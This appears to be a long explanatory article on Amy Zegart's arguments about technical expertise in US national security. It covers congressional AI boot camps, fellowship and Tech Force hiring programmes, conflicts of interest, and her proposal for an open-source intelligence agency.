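# Amy Zegart on AI expertise and technical talent in US national security

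## Zegart's argument and the case of Congress

Amy Zegart is an American political scientist who studies intelligence agencies and the technology that they and the rest of the US government depend on. She is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre at Stanford University, and at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Since 2018 she has argued that Washington has an expertise gap because too few people in government understand advanced technology well enough to oversee, buy or use it. Her proposals cover Congress, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, which consists of the 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. She has worked on Congress the longest, and began teaching its staff in 2014.

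Zegart became known for her work on intelligence failure. Her book *Spying Blind* is about the CIA, the FBI and the origins of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* covers the history of American intelligence and its future. She has also served on the National Security Council staff and led Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Her biography in *The Unforgiving Hour* (2025), CISAC's notice of a talk she gave there, also lists her as a board member of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, a defence contractor. Kratos stands to gain if the Pentagon buys more, and faster, from private firms, and Zegart regularly recommends closer ties between government and industry. Her board seat is relevant to those recommendations, but it has little bearing on whether congressional staff need lessons in computing.

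Her general argument starts from a change in where security technology comes from. For much of the twentieth century, the government funded this technology and supervised the laboratories, so it had people who knew how the technology worked. Satellite navigation and the early internet both began as Defense Department projects. Private companies now develop much of the important technology, especially AI, and sell it to everyone. This is truer of software than of submarines or nuclear warheads, which the government still commissions and controls. Agencies that buy from these companies have to adopt what others have invented, which takes different skills, including spotting products early, judging their quality, writing sensible contracts, and fitting the products into existing work. Without these skills, committees will predictably ask the wrong questions, procurement offices will buy the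 wrong systems, and analysts will leave useful tools unused.

The summary of the 2025 talk also includes the worry that the country increasingly relies on companies whose interests may diverge from national objectives. This worry is slightly at odds with the call for closer ties with the same companies, and the same tension appears in the dispute over Zegart's own courses.

### Three divides

*The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat* appeared in The Atlantic in 2018 and on the news site Defense One. Zegart wrote it with Kevin Childs, who recruited cyber operators for the Air Force. They describe the rift between Silicon Valley and Washington as three divides that have merged.

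One divide is between soldiers and civilians. According to Zegart and Childs, seven in ten homes on a typical street had a veteran after the Second World War. By 2018 only two in ten did, and less than half a percent of the population was on active duty. A senior executive at a large technology firm told them that none of its engineers had ever seen anyone from the military. Zegart and Childs think this distance helps explain why many people in technology companies had deep ethical objections to military work. Google had recently cancelled an AI project with the Pentagon and declined to bid for JEDI, a $10 billion programme to improve the Pentagon's computing.

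Another divide is in training. Most leaders in Washington are lawyers who struggle to follow recent technology, while most in Silicon Valley are engineers who struggle to follow power politics. Students can earn computer science degrees at elite universities without taking a cybersecurity course. The last divide is generational. Thirty years of experience usually gives a person power in policy but leaves an engineer out of date. Washington offices that ask gifted 21-year-olds to answer the phones are therefore competing for them with a rocket company that lets its interns work on launches.

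Much of this is impressionistic. The article draws heavily on remarks by students, executives and a general. In a shorter piece for Lawfare, *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, Zegart had already conceded that culture is "squishy" and hard to measure. The longer article's main remedy for the civil-military and generational divides was the Tech Fellows Program, a year in government for 50 top engineering graduates. Zegart and Childs did have numbers for the training gap, however, and Zegart had been working on it for four years.

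### Lawyers and engineers

By their count, Congress in 2018 had 222 lawyers and eight engineers. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, had 25 members, including 17 lawyers and the Senate's only engineer.

Zegart and Childs also cited as evidence the testimony of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, before Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how the company could sustain a business whose users paid nothing, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads. Lindsey Graham, another senator, wanted to know if Facebook and Twitter were the same. Brian Schatz had a reputation in the Senate for following technology, but he too seemed unsure how social media, email and encrypted messages differed. Zegart and Childs also criticized Facebook. Zuckerberg admitted that his company had concentrated on the good its product could do and had done too little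 to prevent harm, and they took this as proof of how little its leaders had thought about hostile users.

The number of engineers has barely changed since. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists ten in the Congress that sits until January 2027, nine in the House and again one in the Senate, plus two physicists, two chemists and a geologist. It also lists 187 members with law degrees, 140 in the House and 47 in the Senate. Zegart and Childs counted 222 lawyers but do not explain how, so the two figures may measure different things. The count of engineers is also uncertain, because the Service relies on members' declared occupations. IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for the engineering profession, pointed out about another edition of the list that it leaves out members who trained as engineers and then changed careers. Engineers would still be a small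 minority after any plausible correction.

Members' lack of technical training may matter less than Zegart and Childs suggest. A civil engineer who qualified in 1985 has no special insight into language models, and members of Congress vote on farm subsidies without having farmed, relying on staff and advisory agencies. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center based on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, discusses hearings like Zuckerberg's and finds the usual lesson drawn from them shallow. It argues that Congress receives enormous amounts of advice but cannot absorb it, because committees and support agencies have shrunk, offices cannot keep experienced staff, and much of the outside advice is biased, is too dense or does not address policy.

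Staffing figures support this reading. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) reports that the House and Senate employ several thousand fewer staff than in the 1980s, and that the staff of the House science committee fell by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. Neither chamber has a committee devoted to technology. In the spring of 2023, eight committees and subcommittees held a total of at least ten hearings on AI.

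Congress once had a better arrangement. In 1972 it created its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study technical questions at the request of committee chairs. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. According to Transformer's summer 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years and had an annual budget of $22 million when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Newt Gingrich's Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it back, chiefly because it gave lawmakers a source of information other than the industry. He notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

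A partial successor has existed since 2019, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that it is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, who joined Kosar in arguing for a revival as early as 2018, thinks a new office would cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less.

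Fellowships fill part of the remaining gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices for a limited term, and the scientific society AAAS runs a similar scheme. Kiri Wagstaff (2026), for example, spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applying machine learning to space exploration, then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 as an AAAS fellow. Kelly, a former astronaut, is one of the most technical senators, and he still had use for a specialist. However, fellows leave, and some critics think the programmes have too many links to the technology industry. Kosar approves of them on the whole but asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself.

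The number of engineers in Congress is a poor measure of the expertise gap, and the capacity of its staff and support agencies is a better one. Congress sets its own budget and could rebuild its technical staff whenever it liked. Kosar argues that it doesn't because voters think Congress already has too many staff, so few members will argue for more. Part of Zegart's point still holds, because a Congress with more engineers might be more willing to argue for technical staff, though nobody has shown that it would.

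### Teaching the staff

Zegart's own remedy has been to teach congressional staff, who write the briefings and draft the bills. She founded the first Stanford congressional boot camp in August 2014 with Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity specialist, and Russell Wald, who managed government affairs at Hoover. CISAC's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley* describes three days on cybersecurity for two dozen staff from both parties, with 25 presenters, a visit to Google, and an exercise in which the staff played officials and company managers during a cyber crisis. Executives from Microsoft, Visa and Palantir explained how their companies fought crime on their networks. CISAC's *Cybersecurity Boot Camp Draws Congressional Staffers to Stanford* describes a simulation Zegart ran the following year, in which staff played employees of a hacked technology firm and executives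 from Intel, Uber and Palo Alto Networks, acting as its board, questioned them on their plans. By 2017 the boot camp had almost three dozen attendees and a waiting list.

The boot camp's goal was modest. Wald told the technology site VentureBeat, for *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, that someone on the Intelligence Committee had said early on that moving staff from a three to a five on a ten-point scale of general knowledge would do the nation a service.

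Hoover ran a combined course on cybersecurity and AI in 2019, which Wald counts as the first AI boot camp, and HAI held the first one devoted wholly to AI in August 2022. Using travel disclosures, LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 24 attendees in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties each year. A House Committee on Ethics (2025) form for the August 2025 course lists eight names, but Senate staff disclose their travel separately, so the class was probably larger. In a typical year, Stanford teaches about one staff member for every twenty members of Congress. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) also reports a session by Johns Hopkins for about 50 staff in Washington, and others by Princeton.

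The course is for permanent staff at middle and senior level. Stanford HAI excludes congressional fellows and covers flights, lodging and meals for those accepted (*Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, 2026). Excluding fellows makes sense if the aim is to keep knowledge in the institution, since they leave after a year or so. Wald refuses to hold the course in Washington, where daily demands such as a sick child get in the way, and thinks people commit far more once they have to board a plane. Staff learn what the technology can and cannot do and how it may affect society, without building models or using laptops.

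Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for 10–12 August 2026, shows how wide the subject has become. The first day covered data, chips and computing power, methods for making systems safe and robust, and governments' attempts to regulate them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke at dinner on automation and work. On the second day the staff heard about health care, robots, schools and the use of AI in public agencies, followed by an hour on the role of business. On the third day they visited SLAC, the particle accelerator laboratory near the campus, and had sessions on scientific discovery, energy supply, law, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Zegart, the computer scientist Yejin Choi and the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl spoke that afternoon on national security and competition between states. Their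 session lasted 90 minutes, the longest of the 15 held in the classroom.

Her second teaching project is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, an annual book-length primer that explains ten technologies to readers without a technical background. Zegart chairs it with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who now directs Hoover, and Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. The technologies include AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and, in a new chapter for 2026, quantum technologies. More than a hundred Stanford scholars contribute, and Lin edits. The Hoover Institution says that in the year before the 2026 edition, the Review's experts briefed senior officials in the White House, Congress, federal departments and the intelligence community.

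Zegart and her co-chairs launched that edition in the Capitol on 28 January 2026, with Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican. According to the Hoover Institution's account, Rice stressed that the report "is not about policy recommendations". Widom said that about a third of the questions were on AI when she first took the project to Washington two years earlier, and that the share now seemed to be 95 percent. She urged the audience to read the chapter on biotechnology.

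Abstaining from recommendations protects the Review from charges of partisanship but makes it less useful to Congress. The Belfer Center's study recommended that a technical adviser for Congress set out options with evidence for each, because staff often cannot get from an explanation to a decision by themselves. The project is also not entirely neutral. One of its three guiding observations is that academic research is essential to innovation and faces growing risks, and at the launch Zegart spoke of a growing recognition that basic research and universities need more investment. The boot camp's organisers make the same case in their welcome letter. They may well be right, but a university stands to benefit from teaching legislators that funding universities is valuable.

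### Ties to industry

Critics have worried more about companies. Nitasha Tiku covered the August 2023 boot camp for The Washington Post and wrote that, for an academic event, it was "inextricably tied to industry." She cited the speakers and donors, according to the newsletter digest *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023), which reproduces her evidence. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded HAI, had worked at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board. Google's James Manyika gave a talk, and executives from Meta and Anthropic took the final session, on industry's potential role in shaping AI policy. HAI's donors included Reid Hoffman, whose start-up Inflection AI had released a chatbot that May. Hundreds of people had applied for the 28 places.

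Wald replied for Stanford that his division of HAI takes no corporate funding, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, paid most of the cost, according to *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary on the aggregator Best of AI. He had told VentureBeat that briefings from companies such as Microsoft were different because those companies ultimately want to sell a product.

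This addresses who pays for the plane tickets but not how speakers are chosen. At the main dinner of the 2026 programme, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, appeared in conversation with Rice and Li. Nvidia's revenue depends on what Washington lets it sell abroad. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff on AI, told Transformer that the company has plenty of chip experts and an obvious commercial stake in the rules. Stanford researchers led nearly all the classroom sessions, but researchers at Stanford often have ties to companies. One of the two speakers on chips advises TSMC, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer, as its chief scientist, and Li now runs her own AI company.

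A trip in May 2026 gives some idea of what a course run by a clearly interested party looks like. Donald Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the ITI Institute, an offshoot of the technology industry's trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Those companies were lobbying for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. Four days after the aides got home, two members of the House published a draft bill that would bar new state AI regulations for three years. The timing doesn't show that the trip influenced the bill, since a 269-page draft takes longer than four days to write. Stanford's course is much more independent. It gives most of its hours to people who do not lobby, including critics of the industry. Still, Zegart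 chose Silicon Valley because she wanted staff to meet the people who build the technology, so some closeness to the industry is part of the design. The practical remedy would be to put a critic or a regulator on the stage with a guest like Huang.

### What the courses change

Nobody appears to have measured the boot camps' effect, and the evidence for them consists of stories from the people who run them. In October 2015 Zegart said that the course had already benefited legislation, a claim that the summary of the Hoover Institution's *Decoding Cyber Threats* (2015) repeats without naming a law. Two years later, in CISAC's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*, she said that a lawyer on Senator John McCain's staff had attended, and that McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, afterwards visited Stanford and consulted its experts. Lin reported regular calls from former participants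 who wanted advice on bills, and credited the boot camp with leading to his seat on a presidential cybersecurity commission. These accounts are believable, but they mostly show that staff learned whom to call, not that anyone moved from a three to a five. Knowing whom to call is still useful in an institution that struggles to find disinterested experts.

Stanford could evaluate the program at little cost. It could test participants before and after the three days, and again a year later. Because far more people apply than it can take, it could also choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery, then compare the bills, hearing questions and witness choices of those who attended with those of applicants who stayed in Washington.

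Courses cannot close all of the gap. Six weeks after the August boot camp, Eric McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the argument over regulation. A Senate aide could spend an hour at Stanford learning about AI agents, but her office's rules would keep her from trying the systems her senator was preparing to regulate.

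## A one-year government fellowship for young engineers

The Tech Fellows Program, the main proposal in Zegart and Childs's 2018 article, would bring outside engineers into government for a year, whereas the boot camps teach people who already work there. Zegart and Childs envisioned a younger version of the White House Fellows, a programme that gives promising professionals a year with senior officials. As they described it on Defense One, the government would pick the 50 most talented American engineering students leaving college and place them directly with leaders such as the secretary of defense, the Air Force chief of staff or the commander of US forces in the Middle East.

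The fellows would work on the most important projects. They could defer a company job or take leave from one, knowing that the others in the group would also return to industry. The program would hold special events to help the 50 fellows form a lifelong network, because one Stanford student had told Zegart and Childs that people care a great deal about their cohort.

Fellows could also choose projects that fitted their values. An engineer who refused to improve the Pentagon's targeting software might be glad to protect American satellites from attack. The programme would also have to compete with technology companies on housing, transport and location. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has work that would suit the fellows, but is based at Fort Meade in Maryland, and Zegart and Childs thought top engineers would rather live in Austin, Seattle, San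 Francisco, New York or Denver.

These conditions are hard to meet together. The defense secretary works at the Pentagon and the Middle East commander in Tampa, so a fellow who insists on Seattle cannot work near either of them. A fellow who refuses some work on moral grounds may have to turn down the most important project, which in a defense department is often a weapon. Zegart and Childs do not say which condition should take priority, and they give no salary or budget.

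### Ambassadors, not lifers

Zegart and Childs wanted fellows to leave government after their year, whereas people who run most programs for bringing in technologists hope that some will stay. They wrote that the Pentagon should create "ambassadors, not lifers", because it needed security-minded engineers inside technology companies more than it needed career technologists of its own. New graduates are open to experiences that shape the rest of their lives. A fellow who had spent a year with a general would go on to work at Google or a start-up, where her colleagues would have a friend who knew what the military did and why.

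The fellowship would do more to reduce the distance between soldiers and engineers than to close the expertise gap. A defense secretary would get a bright technologist each year, but each new one would have to start from scratch. Stanford's boot camp avoids this problem by admitting only permanent staff. After ten years the programme would have about 500 alumni, nearly all of them outside government. Zegart and Childs are counting on those alumni to be unusually influential. That is plausible for 50 people chosen as the best of their year, but they cite no evidence from the White House Fellows or any similar scheme that alumni change their colleagues' minds.

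### What the students said

The evidence for the fellowship comes from conversations at Stanford. Admiral Mike Rogers, who led the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told undergraduates there that industry offered money while government offered a mission bigger than themselves, but the speech did not impress them. Zegart and Childs later tried the same message on a focus group of computer science majors, who shook their heads. Anna Mitchell, a senior, said people choose companies partly because they want to do social good, and would laugh at the idea that only government work has an impact. Michael Karr, a junior, said an engineer working on self-driving cars could be saving lives, and that contrasting companies with country put off people who were undecided.

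In her earlier piece for Lawfare, Zegart wrote that policymakers and engineers differ in, among other things, what they think makes a career meaningful. The students led her and Childs to conclude that the Pentagon should offer young engineers hard problems early, without making them spend a lifetime working their way up first. Childs's own recruiting line was that cyber operations would earn you a medal if you did them for the Air Force and get you arrested if you did them for anyone else.

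A focus group can reasonably show that a slogan annoys people, but it is a poor way to find out what would recruit them. These students attended one elite university, and the article does not say how many took part or how Zegart and Childs chose them. Nobody offered them jobs, and students who talk about impact may still take the highest salary when they graduate. The article has no figures on whether Childs's line or any other brought in more recruits. The Pentagon would have learned more by sending two versions of a recruiting email to similar students and counting the applications.

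For the longer term, Zegart and Childs wanted a new model for civilian talent. They called Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists at the Pentagon, "green shoots surrounded by red tape". They quoted Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, who wanted people to move in and out of government so freely that "revolving door" would become a compliment. Congress could hold hearings and write the best ideas into the annual defence bill. If it did not, the Pentagon could set up an office to develop talent programmes quickly, as it had already done for weapons.

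Their precedent was the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. College enrolment more than doubled within a decade, though baby boomers also reached college age in those years. The Sputnik comparison is still in use, and *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) applies it to an AI model trained in China.

### Corps, forces and reserves

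The federal government has since tried or considered several broadly similar programs. Zegart and Childs did not necessarily influence them, since short tours in government were a familiar idea by 2018.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president, proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps. The commission's *Technical Talent in Government*, which summarizes a chapter of its final report, describes civilians who would keep their main careers and work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The commission borrowed the idea from the military reserves. Unlike Zegart and Childs, it thought temporary staff were not enough, so it also wanted permanent digital corps inside the agencies, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, and a degree-granting academy to train civilian technologists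 for government.

The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, started in August 2021 and took its first fellows in June 2022. Its work has been useful and mostly civilian. Fellows built a dashboard on organ transplants and moved a National Institutes of Health website to the cloud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). The program is also small, with 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, which also reports around 250 hires in the Biden administration's separate AI Talent Surge between October 2023 and 2024.

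The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025, is much larger. OPM, the government's human resources agency, set out to place 1,000 early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years each. Salaries range from roughly $130,000 to $195,000, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Tech Force Launches to Hire 1,000 Early-Career Technologists*. Companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir agreed to help train and mentor participants and to recruit from the programme's alumni.

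In mid-2026 the Pentagon added its own branch, War Force, the nearest thing yet to the Tech Fellows Program. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* that it will recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems. The announcement promised them access to "policymaking and national-scale impact", according to Tucker (2026) in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*. This is close to the pitch Zegart and Childs recommended, but the term is twice as long and there are many more places, so War Force cannot have every recruit work alongside a four-star general.

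In June 2026, President Trump ordered OPM to start setting up another scheme within 120 days, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who could help when needed. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), did not set the reserve's size, terms or pay. On 1 December OPM briefly published a draft recruiting site before taking it down and saying staff had posted it by mistake. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarises a report in The Washington Sun, describes volunteers who would keep their day jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies.

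| Scheme | Size | Term | Pay | Employer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Fellows Program | 50 | One year | Not given | Offices of senior security leaders | Proposed in 2018 |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | Not given in the summary | At least 38 days a year | Not given in the summary | Federal agencies, part-time | Proposed in 2021 |
| US Tech Force | Goal of 1,000 in the first cohort | Two years | About $130,000 to $195,000 | Federal agencies | About 500 at work in November 2026 |
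| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Not set | On call | Apparently unpaid | Members' own companies, with temporary government status | Draft site withdrawn in December 2026 |

### Pay, paperwork and clearances

Tech Force is a fair test of whether the government's main problem is its message. OPM director Scott Kupor extended the application deadline in January 2026 because of "tremendous interest", though he gave no numbers. He had hoped the first cohort would be in place as early as the end of March. By May the programme had made 180 to 200 hires, ten of whom had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Kupor told the site he was learning that government hiring "does take time".

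FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in November, half the original goal. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans in federal hiring had made it hard to bring in Tech Force candidates. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post. A programme for the 50 best graduates in the country could run into the same rule, since few of them will have served in the military.

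OPM has also had fewer people to do the work: its staff fell 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026). More than half of those who left had at least 11 years of service. Across the government, the administration pushed out almost 20,000 technology employees before it began recruiting for Tech Force, so even a full cohort of 1,000 would replace about one in twenty of them. The recruits are also much less experienced than many of the people they replace.

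There is still a case for bringing in young people, since only about 7 percent of federal employees are under 30, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). In August 2026, OPM set a goal that early-career workers make up at least a third of outside hires, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

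The AI commission gives Zegart and Childs some support on the message. It acknowledged that the government pays less than industry, hires slowly and takes too long over security clearances. But it thought the biggest obstacle was the perception, often correct, that technologists in government cannot do meaningful work with modern tools. It based this on staff discussions with the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service, so this view too rests on impressions. If the perception is often correct, a better message will still leave recruits disappointed unless the agencies first supply the computers, the data and the interesting problems.

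Zegart and Childs do not mention security clearances, which are a particular difficulty for a one-year post. A graduate who starts in September and waits until March for access to secret work has lost half the fellowship. The government could start the checks during a student's final year, or extend the term to two years as Tech Force does. The draft site for the AI reserve avoided the wait by asking for people who already had clearances, which rules out many of the engineers who build the leading models.

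### Conflicts of interest

Roper's favorable view of the revolving door leaves out conflicts of interest. A fellow with a deferred job at a cloud company could spend a year learning what the defense secretary plans to buy, then join a firm that hopes to sell it. Zegart and Childs do not discuss this risk. It is smaller for new graduates, because they own little stock and sign no contracts, and the Pentagon could keep them away from purchases that involve their future employers.

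The later programmes have a harder problem with conflicts of interest. Tech Force takes some managers from its partner companies for temporary service, and according to the Wikipedia entry *United States Tech Force*, recruits on leave from a company may keep their shares in it. Several of the partners sell to the government. Members of the AI reserve would probably become special government employees, a temporary status that drew close ethical scrutiny when Elon Musk's cost-cutting team used it. Officials said that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This rule is sensible, but it would deprive the Pentagon of some of the best advice. If a company's AI model failed during a military operation, the reserve could not consult the engineers who knew most about it, because they would work for that company.

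Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told The Washington Sun, in remarks that Dagens repeats, that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. She said volunteers need permanent colleagues who can identify the weak points and judge the advice. The commission had similarly warned in 2021 that an agency that relies on contractors for all its digital expertise eventually cannot tell what it should buy.

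### From Google to Anthropic

The fellowship was also a response to companies that avoided working with the military. Google was the main example in 2018, when it dropped its Pentagon AI project on ethical grounds while helping Beijing with a censored search engine. Zegart later co-hosted a Hoover Institution symposium on the problem with Raj Shah and H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser.

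The premise that technology companies shun Washington now needs revising. Google's public-sector arm is a Tech Force partner, alongside Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, although helping to train civil servants differs from building weapons. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 was about the terms of military use, as Anthropic would not let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Stephens (2026), in *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*, called 27 February a flash point in a cold war between Silicon Valley and Washington. He co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, which has an interest in the outcome.

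Trump took the government's side in his June memorandum, which requires the security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and exceptions can last no more than a year. The Tech Fellows Program would have let an engineer refuse a project while someone else did the work. A supplier that refuses a use on behalf of all its engineers is a much bigger obstacle to a commander, and the memorandum largely rules out such refusals.

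A year at the Pentagon probably would not settle this kind of disagreement. Zegart and Childs assumed that engineers who got to know the military would become more willing to help it. Some would, but others might return with better-informed objections to some uses of their software, particularly if they had seen how often it made mistakes. In a March piece from the security think tank CNAS (2026), a former chief risk officer of the NSA recalled an earlier rift with technology companies that followed a loss of public trust in intelligence operations. The former officer's first lesson was that the government must be open enough about its use of technology to win that trust back.

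## AI skills and a new open-source agency for US intelligence

Zegart wants the intelligence community to have a separate agency for open-source intelligence, as well as new recruits. Open-source intelligence draws on material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. She first made the case for the agency in a 2019 Foreign Affairs article with Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. CISAC's *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* reprints the opening, in which they credit the intelligence agencies with great success against terrorism and warn that new technology is eroding the agencies' older advantages.

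Zegart (2021) recommended the agency as one of four steps in *The Moment of Reckoning*, a policy brief for Stanford HAI. Her 2022 book, *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, developed the ideas in the 2019 article of the same name. According to Law & Liberty's review, *U.S. Intelligence’s Moment of Reckoning*, the book urges intelligence agencies to work with private companies, exploit open data and serve people outside government, and calls Congress the least reformed part of the system. A reviewer for The Cipher Brief, a national security site, wished the book had said more about the future, including whether to create an open-source agency. Zegart (2023) argues for the agency at more length in *I Spy a Problem*, a chapter in a book on defence budgets.

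### Open data and cheap tools

Zegart thinks the purpose of intelligence is decision advantage, which means understanding events sooner and better than an adversary. The United States long had this advantage partly because few others could afford spy satellites or collect information on a large scale. Now anyone can buy satellite images. When Iran said in 2020 that a small fire had damaged an industrial shed, two researchers, working separately with only computers and the internet, showed within hours that the building was a nuclear centrifuge facility. A year later, a research centre in California used commercial images to find more than 200 new missile silos in China.

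The tools for analysing such material have spread too. Zegart said at a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations panel with Morell, transcribed as *A National Intelligence Strategy for the New Technology Age*, that anyone could get the algorithms, computing power and training data that AI requires. Google rented out computing power for 13.5 cents an hour. One of her students had looked at 15,000 leading AI papers and found that 85 percent used one of four training libraries.

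Zegart herself corrected that picture in 2023. Only a handful of large companies can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. But using one is cheap, so small states and armed groups still benefit.

The United States can buy the same images, use the same models, and combine them with secrets that others lack, so it has lost exclusive access more than it has lost knowledge. Public discoveries can also make a crisis harder to settle. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Zegart thinks he might not have dared if anyone could have watched their removal.

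Zegart thinks analysts need AI because they already have more material than they can read. One soldier in the Middle East counted 10,000 classified intelligence emails that he received in 120 days. Her best example of how AI can help is a 2021 Stanford study, in which an algorithm counted trucks travelling from China to North Korea in hundreds of satellite images 225 times faster than an experienced analyst, and just as accurately.

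Machines are unusually well suited to counting trucks in images, since the trucks look alike and each image has a right answer. The analyst still has to work out what the trucks are carrying and why there are more of them this month. Zegart wants AI to free people for this kind of work, including considering alternative explanations. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* takes the idea further and describes a possible process in which agencies first use open sources and AI to identify the important questions, then have human spies investigate them.

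### The case for a separate agency

The 2021 brief called for a technology strategy covering the whole intelligence community, a separate open-source agency, easier hiring of scientists and engineers, and closer work with industry and universities. It also proposed a commission to help prepare the reforms. At the 2019 panel, Morell had said that he and Zegart realised they had no full strategy when the editors of Foreign Affairs pressed them for one. He also doubted that a commission would be enough, since he had just served on one that had very little impact.

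The proposal for a new open-source agency is much more definite. In 2019 the CIA ran most open-source collection, and Zegart and Morell compared this to keeping the air force inside the army. An organisation that exists to steal secrets will give its money and promotions to the people who steal them. Zegart adds that open-source intelligence has no agency with the budget, hiring power or say in decisions to champion it.

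She supports this with her research on the 11 September attacks. In early 2000, between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to information about two al-Qaeda operatives who later helped hijack a plane. For about a year and a half, nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist, mainly because the CIA had never made a habit of doing so. More money would not have changed that habit. Intelligence spending rose 49 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2022, but she argues that the agencies are struggling to adapt again.

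This is good evidence that agencies neglect work outside their routines, but weaker evidence that a new agency would do better. Zegart can point to the National Counterterrorism Center, one of the changes she credits with preventing another catastrophic attack, but that center handles secret material and had an obviously urgent mission from the start. The air force comparison is also limited, because the Army and Navy still needed aircraft of their own after 1947 and kept them. Analysts in the other 18 agencies would likewise still need open sources every day.

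The new agency would also serve as a test bed. A company with a new program for reading satellite images could try it there on commercial images, with staff who needed no clearances. If the program worked, the agency would pass it to colleagues who handle classified images. At present, a start-up may have to meet security requirements before anyone in intelligence can find out whether its product is any good.

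Recruits could start work at once, and the agency could open offices in the cities that Zegart and Childs thought top engineers preferred. Interviewers from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point asked Zegart about Bellingcat, a group of mostly amateur investigators who showed that Russians were behind the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. She said the agency's most important job would be to learn continuously from such groups. Amateur investigators also make mistakes, as when Reddit users named two innocent people as suspects after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

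### Objections to a nineteenth agency

Zegart has studied coordination failures for most of her career, and another agency means more to coordinate. She told the 2019 panel that she and Morell were reluctant to suggest one but thought open sources too important to leave at the CIA. In her 2023 chapter, she grants that a nineteenth agency may seem duplicative but argues that attempts to improve open-source work inside the existing agencies have repeatedly failed.

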